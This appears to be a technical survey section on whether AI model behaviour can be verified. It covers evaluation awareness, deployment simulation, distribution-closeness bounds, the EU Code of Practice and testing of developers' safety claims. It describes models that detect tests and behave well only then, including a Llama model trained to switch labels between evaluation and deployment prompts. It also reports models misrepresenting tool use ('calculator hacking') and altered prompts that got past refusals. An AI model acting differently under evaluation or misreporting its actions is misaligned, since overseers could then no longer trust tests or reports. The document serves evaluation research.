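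### Does evaluation awareness make alignment unverifiable?

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests cannot verify whether an evaluation-aware model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in every situation, not just the tested ones. In the paper's setup, the evaluator observes a finite set of situations, and the model's behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with being in a test. The theorem assumes that two models exist with different underlying goals or norms that behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others. It concludes that no test confined to the tested situations can tell the two models apart.

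Nearly all of the conclusion is already in that last assumption. The two models' action probabilities are assumed equal in the tested situations, so multiplying them shows that each possible record of the test has the same probability under both models. The proof doesn't use the signal that reveals a test or any property of alignment, so it would apply equally to another trait, such as being good at long division.

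Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result is closely related to conformance testing, where a tester can't rule out faults in paths that no test exercises. In Santos-Grueiro's view, the difference is that the evaluator wants to learn a hidden norm rather than check conformity to a fixed specification. This difference affects how to interpret the result, but the proof does not use it.

Evaluation awareness makes it more plausible that a model could pass every test and still behave badly elsewhere. Without it, the model's lapses would have to fall outside the tested situations by luck. A model that can detect tests can systematically avoid lapses during them, and adding more tests of the same kind will not expose the problem.

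The paper illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always mark the safe path. In use, they are missing half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each ran 100,000 episodes in each setting:

| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
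| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Layouts without guardrails make up half of the layouts in use and none of those in the test, so no finite $B$ exists. The second agent fails on roughly 97% of these layouts, so including even one in every 1,000 test layouts would have exposed it. We would then expect about 97 failures in 100,000 episodes on top of the eight or so that the test recorded.

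Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label under a system prompt announcing an evaluation and another under a prompt announcing deployment. The model chose the right label every time with the exact wording from training. With paraphrases of the two prompts, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and it gave the deployment label in only one of the 1,440 cases that called for it. This shows that a developer can train such a switch into a model, though this one depended on particular wording. The result is not evidence that ordinary training produces such a switch.

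The paper's most useful result for an evaluator is an upper bound on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in nats, between what the model can observe and whether it is in a test or in use, with both equally likely. Then the TV distance between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If $I=0.005$, for example, no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other.

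The guessing game gives a simpler version. Suppose no judge who sees what the model sees can tell test from use with probability above $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tau$. Then the TV between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most $\tau$, because otherwise a judge could do better by running the model and reading its response. To use this bound, an evaluator has to show that test prompts and real prompts have nearly the same distribution, which is the original problem of certifying closeness, applied to prompts instead of responses.

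### Simulating deployment with real conversations

Taking the test prompts from real use avoids much of this problem. OpenAI does so in a method called *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe:

1. Sample recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
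2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use a grader model to estimate how often each known kind occurs, and record these rates as predictions.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method among the company's current measures.

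A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of full transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from real use. A judge can therefore tell the two apart almost perfectly, and $\tau$ is at least about 0.93. For simulated deployment, the detector's rate was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real use, so at most about 14%. This low rate is encouraging, but it comes from only one detector, and a better one might find clues that this one missed.

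Williams and colleagues finalized their predictions for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected some errors in the analysis. The table shows rates for some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Predicted | Observed | Error factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
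| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted whether 12 of them would rise or fall. Predictions from OpenAI's older set of deliberately difficult prompts were right for 7. The simulation did less well against the forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. It beat that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it beat the forecast in 8.

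In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation missed most of it even though the prompts were real. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, mainly in how the model's tools and sampling worked. When they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, the rates still differed from those in real use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

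Agents make this harder because their tools act on outside systems, so running an untested agent live could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network access. A judge model shown one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time (chance is 50%). When the second model lacked this extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

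Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use public conversations. The study repeated the simulation with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

A developer could also use such prompts to estimate the average TV between an old model and a new one. With both models' probabilities and 700,000 prompts, the ratio estimator would be accurate to within about 0.002. But two releases that only phrase things differently may have a TV close to 1 on long answers, so the rates of particular misbehaviours are more informative. Either measurement covers only the next response in a conversation that the old model began. Users may write different prompts once they are talking to the new model. In the study, the rates of many misbehaviours also varied more from week to week within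 one model's deployment than between successive models.

Simulated conversations are unlikely to reveal very rare behaviour. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including a single case. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case, because someone has to notice the pattern. For an audit of about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues assumed that the search would find any misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Even then, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least 2.86 times per 100,000 responses. A behaviour just below that threshold would occur more than 2,800 times a day on a service that gives 100 million daily responses.

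One proposal is to sample more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. This would help with rare failures on familiar kinds of prompt, but not with failures on prompts that no earlier conversation contains, which users will send if a new model has tools or abilities its predecessor lacked.

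## Closeness for a limited class of observers

Suppose a new version of a customer service model opens every reply with "Hello" instead of "Hi" and is otherwise unchanged. The total variation distance (TV) between the two versions' output distributions is 1, although no customer is worse off. An evaluator who can list the properties that matter can require closeness on those alone, and a finite battery can certify it without any assumption about the model class.

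### When total variation asks too much

Let $\mathcal F$ be a family of functions that give each response a number, and suppose that every harm or benefit the evaluator cares about is the expected value of a function in $\mathcal F$. The integral probability metric of $\mathcal F$ then bounds the difference between the two models in each of these harms and benefits, even if their total variation distance is large.

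Suppose that a wrongly promised refund costs the company £40 and a rude reply costs it £5. If a battery tests for both and neither gap exceeds 0.01, the expected costs of the two models differ by at most £0.45 per reply.

Some harms can't be expressed as the expected value of a function of a single response. If a financial assistant recommends the same share to a million users, it may move the market even though each recommendation is harmless by itself. A test for this kind of harm has to evaluate many responses together.

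### Functions close to a combination of tests

A battery distance of $d$ limits the gap to $Kd$ on any linear combination $g=c+\sum_i\alpha_i t_i$ of the tests, where $K=\sum_i|\alpha_i|$. For a mixture of tests, $K=1$. Now suppose the function of interest, $f$, is not a combination of the tests, but some $g$ stays within $\eta$ of it on every response. Replacing $f$ by $g$ changes each model's expected value by at most $\eta$, so

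$$\bigl|\mathbb E_P f-\mathbb E_Q f\bigr|\;\le\;Kd+2\eta.$$

Let $f$ be a doctor's rating, from 0 to 1, of how dangerous a reply is. Three tests in the battery check whether the reply omits a drug interaction, gives too high a dose, or fails to recommend seeing a doctor. If some mixture of these tests is always within 0.08 of the doctor's rating, a battery distance of 0.01 limits the gap between the two models' average danger ratings to $0.01+0.16=0.17$. If a combination with $K=3$ is always within 0.02, the limit is $0.03+0.04=0.07$. The second limit is lower because most of the first came from approximation error.

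If the two distributions are unrestricted, no better bound exists. By linear programming duality, the smallest value of $Kd+2\eta$ over all combinations equals the largest gap on $f$ that a battery distance of $d$ allows. The constant $\tfrac12$ is within $\tfrac12$ of every test, which gives the useless bound of 1. For some tests, such as parity when the battery reads only some of the bits, no combination gives a smaller bound.

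The evaluator can also measure the remainder $f-g$ directly. Estimating the gap on $f$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 1,476 ratings by the doctor for each model. But the gap on $f$ is the sum of the gap on $g$, which the cheap tests can measure very precisely, and the gap on $f-g$. If $f-g$ always lies between −0.08 and 0.08, estimating its gap to within 0.05 with the same confidence takes only 38 ratings per model.

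### Observers with limited computing power

Instead of listing functions, we can define $\mathcal F$ by the effort it takes to compute them. Cryptographers call two distributions *computationally indistinguishable* if no test that runs within a given budget has more than a tiny gap. (In the theory, the budget can be any polynomial in the length of the input, and the gap must shrink faster than one over any polynomial.)

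A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a random seed of 256 bits into a million bits. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so the TV distance between its output and truly random bits is almost exactly 1. Yet for a good generator, nobody knows a practical test that can distinguish its output from random bits, and much of modern encryption relies on this.

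A small distance over a family of this kind doesn't bound TV, even though the family includes tests nobody has thought of. Suppose one model is uniform on $2^{250}$ responses and another is uniform on a randomly chosen half of them. Their TV is one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any particular test has a gap of 0.01 or more is below $e^{-10^{71}}$. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ programs of up to a million bits, so for almost every choice of half, all of them have gaps below 0.01.

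Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, prove a more general result. Any distribution $P$ that spreads its probability widely enough, however complicated it is, has a simple substitute that passes all tests of bounded complexity. We can prove a version of this by starting with a uniform $Q$ and correcting it repeatedly:

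1. Look for a test $t$ in the family whose pass rate under $Q$ exceeds its pass rate under $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$. (If the pass rate is too low instead, use $1-t$.)
2. Multiply each probability $Q(y)$ by $e^{-\varepsilon t(y)}$, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call the new distribution $Q'$.
3. Repeat until no such test exists.

To show that this stops, we use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\bigl(P(y)/Q(y)\bigr)$. Since $e^{-u}\le 1-u+u^2/2$ for $u\ge0$, each correction reduces the divergence by

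$$-\varepsilon P(t)-\ln\sum_y Q(y)e^{-\varepsilon t(y)}\;\ge\;\varepsilon\bigl(Q(t)-P(t)\bigr)-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\;>\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

The divergence is never negative, so the number of corrections is at most $2/\varepsilon^2$ times the starting divergence. If $P$ is uniform on half of all responses, the starting divergence is $\ln 2$, and with $\varepsilon=0.01$ there are at most 13,863 corrections. This limit doesn't depend on how many tests the family contains.

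If the tests are yes-no, the probability that the final $Q$ gives a response depends only on how many of the tests used in the corrections the response passes. Trevisan and colleagues also show how to sample from such a substitute efficiently. No test in the family can detect any structure in $P$ that this substitute lacks.

### Indistinguishability from minimising the loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) examines whether this also makes the model's longer passages resemble those in the documents. Let $P$ now be the distribution of training documents, each $n$ tokens long, and $Q$ the model's output distribution.

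A *next-k-token distinguisher* is a yes-no test that takes the beginning of a document and the $k$ tokens that follow. Suppose we draw a document from $P$ and cut it at a random position. The test's *advantage* is its pass rate when the next $k$ tokens are sampled from $Q$ given the beginning, minus its pass rate on the document's own next $k$ tokens. For example, with $k = 50$, a distinguisher might pass any continuation that contains a mismatched bracket. If 4% of the model's continuations pass and 1% of the real ones do, the advantage is 0.03.

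Cao and Vempala show that any distinguisher with an advantage can be used to improve the model. If the advantage is $a$, they multiply by $e^{-a}$ the probability of every $k$-token continuation that passes, then rescale, much as in the proof above. Stretches of $k$ tokens that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so this correction can't apply at every position. They therefore sort the stretches into $k$ groups, so that no two stretches in the same group overlap, and correct the group with the largest advantage. This reduces the divergence by at least $a^2n/(4k)$.

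The training *loss* is the average of $-\ln Q(\text{next token})$ over the documents. It equals the divergence divided by $n$, plus a constant that depends only on $P$. Therefore, if a distinguisher has advantage $a$, some other model has a loss lower by at least $a^2/(4k)$. In the bracket example, this bound is 0.0000045.

It follows that if no slightly larger model has a noticeably lower loss, no distinguisher has a large advantage. The main theorem turns this into a training procedure:

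1. Choose a model size at random from a large range, and find the model of that size with the lowest loss.
2. Do the same for the next size up.
3. If the loss fell by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, keep the first model. Otherwise, move up one size and repeat.

A model that guesses uniformly has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and no loss is below zero, so only a limited number of steps can reduce the loss by $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$ or more. With $k=50$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and Llama 3's vocabulary, that number is at most about 940,000. Cao and Vempala make the range ten times this limit, so the procedure stops after two sizes with probability at least 0.9. Every next-$k$-token distinguisher in a class of limited size and running time then has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ against the resulting model, whatever the document length.

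The guarantee comes entirely from minimising the loss, so nobody has to run a test or even know what the distinguishers are. If a developer trains two models in this way on the same documents, both are within $\varepsilon$ of the documents on every distinguisher in the class, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The class is too large for any battery to establish this by running each test. The impossibility argument for finite batteries doesn't apply here, because the loss depends on the probabilities that the model gives to real text, which pass rates don't measure.

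However, the theorem applies only when both the model and the distinguishers are recurrent neural networks, whereas most current language models are transformers. For distinguishers with 1,000 nodes and the values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ above, the bound on the model's size is roughly $4\times10^{11}$ nodes, leaving out constants, which is manageable in principle. But the network in the proof corrects its probabilities by going through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens, so even with a two-letter alphabet, the bound on its running time is on the order of $10^{335{,}000}$ steps.

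Cao and Vempala think that some cases like this are unavoidable. Suppose each document consists of a large random number followed by its prime factors. A small distinguisher can check the factors by multiplying them, but most experts believe that finding them is intractable.

The procedure also requires the lowest loss that any network of the chosen size can achieve on the true distribution of documents. Developers use gradient descent on a finite sample, which may not reach this minimum, and the paper leaves open how much data would be enough. An outside auditor would find it hard to check that a developer had reached the minimum.

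The prefixes all come from training documents, so the theorem gives no guarantee for users whose prompts look different. The advantage is an average over positions, so it can be small even if the model occasionally fails. Developers also usually train a model further to make it behave differently from the documents, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting model.

### Tests that nobody has written yet

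The main objection to choosing a family $\mathcal F$ is that nobody knows all the relevant functions in advance. Users find new purposes for a model, and attackers look for properties that the evaluator didn't test.

A family defined by computing power contains every test that a user or attacker could run within the budget, so it seems to avoid this problem. But an evaluator can't certify closeness for such a family by testing. For programs of up to 1,000 bytes, 2.2 million responses from each model to a given prompt are enough to put all the observed gaps within 0.05 of the true gaps, with 95% confidence, but the evaluator would have to run about $2^{8000}$ programs on those responses. The evaluator can instead train a classifier to look for a large gap. If it finds none, the search may just have been too weak, and a single program that it missed could be enough for an attacker.

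Attackers can also collect many responses and analyse them together. Livni and Mansour showed that, for a fixed battery, small gaps on single responses don't limit the gap on a test that reads pairs. They can limit it when the tests include all programs up to a certain size. If a program distinguishes the models using $k$ responses, we can write all but one of those responses into the program. For some choice of the stored responses, this gives a single-response test with at least $1/k$ of the original gap. So if no single-response test has a gap above $\varepsilon$, no test of $k$ responses has a gap above $k\varepsilon$, as long as the program with the stored responses still fits within the size limit. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound gives no protection against an attacker who collects 1,000 responses.

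An evaluator who stores both models' responses can later evaluate new functions on them. When someone reports a new kind of harm, the evaluator can write a test for it and run it on the stored responses without querying either model again. This works only if the harm shows up on the prompts in the original battery. Attackers choose their own prompts, and the stored responses contain no information about how the models respond to those.

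### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarly limited notion of closeness, defining a "similarly safe or safer" model "with regard to a systemic risk". The Code requires developers to always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model can qualify for one risk and fail for another, so each risk in effect has its own family of functions.

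Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If a developer releases three sizes together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it has little more to do for them. This is reasonable for risks that grow with capability, but less convincing for risks that depend on how reliably a model refuses, since a smaller model may be easier to trick.

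The Code gives no number for the "negligible margin of error" by which a new model's benchmark scores may exceed the reference model's, yet this choice can decide whether the new model passes. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and a benchmark has 500 questions. By luck alone, the new model will score more than one percentage point above the reference about 36% of the time. With a margin of one point, it has only about a 1% chance of passing ten such benchmarks. A margin of ten points would let nearly every equal model pass, but also many that are several points more capable. The Code tells developers to allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but leaves its size to them.

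Published copies of the Code differ on which benchmarks count. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, while the July 2025 PDF refers only to relevant benchmarks. In both versions, a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, come under the separate condition about known differences. A developer who has looked less carefully will know of fewer differences. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

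The rules for reference models limit how far small changes can add up. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. So a developer apparently can't approve each version just by comparing it with a previous one that also skipped parts of the assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

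The status exempts a developer from independent external evaluation before release and from the duty to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. Outsiders therefore have less opportunity to find differences that the developer's own tests missed.

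Others have criticised more generally how much the rules leave to developers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena's opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. It can also run its own evaluations, including tests that a developer left out.

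### Which documented claims a prompt can test

Developers also make written claims about their models' behaviour in release documents. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, checked how many of these claims someone with ordinary access could test. They found 56 safety claims about self-harm and mental health, violent content, and bias in the documents for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 were *prompt-testable*, meaning responses to suitable prompts could provide evidence for or against them. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

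A benchmark can include prompts on a claim's topic without testing the claim. Moshood and colleagues matched the 29 claims to 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found that 17 of the claims had at least one relevant prompt. That is 30% of all 56 claims, although another benchmark might cover more. Checking whether the model refused was the right test for 9 of the 17. It would be the wrong test for a claim that a model will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", because a harmful response is consistent with that claim.

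Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then made 1,836 altered versions, using seven kinds of change. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original request seemed to comply with the altered one. People checked these cases and confirmed only 19. In the rest, the altered prompt no longer had the same harmful intent or the model hadn't complied. A battery that relied on these judges could report a large gap between two models that differed only in how often the judges wrongly flagged their responses.

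Moshood and colleagues report that the 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims, but this count depends on reading the claims broadly. One claim describes how Claude Opus 4.8 abstains on a particular set of questions about bias, and adds that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The counterexample is a request for ethnic slurs, which the model answered with a list. The response is a failure, but it is debatable whether the claim covered such requests. The claim would have been clear if it had specified its prompts and an acceptable failure rate. Moshood and colleagues report no counterexamples to the remaining three claims, and they don't treat this as verification.
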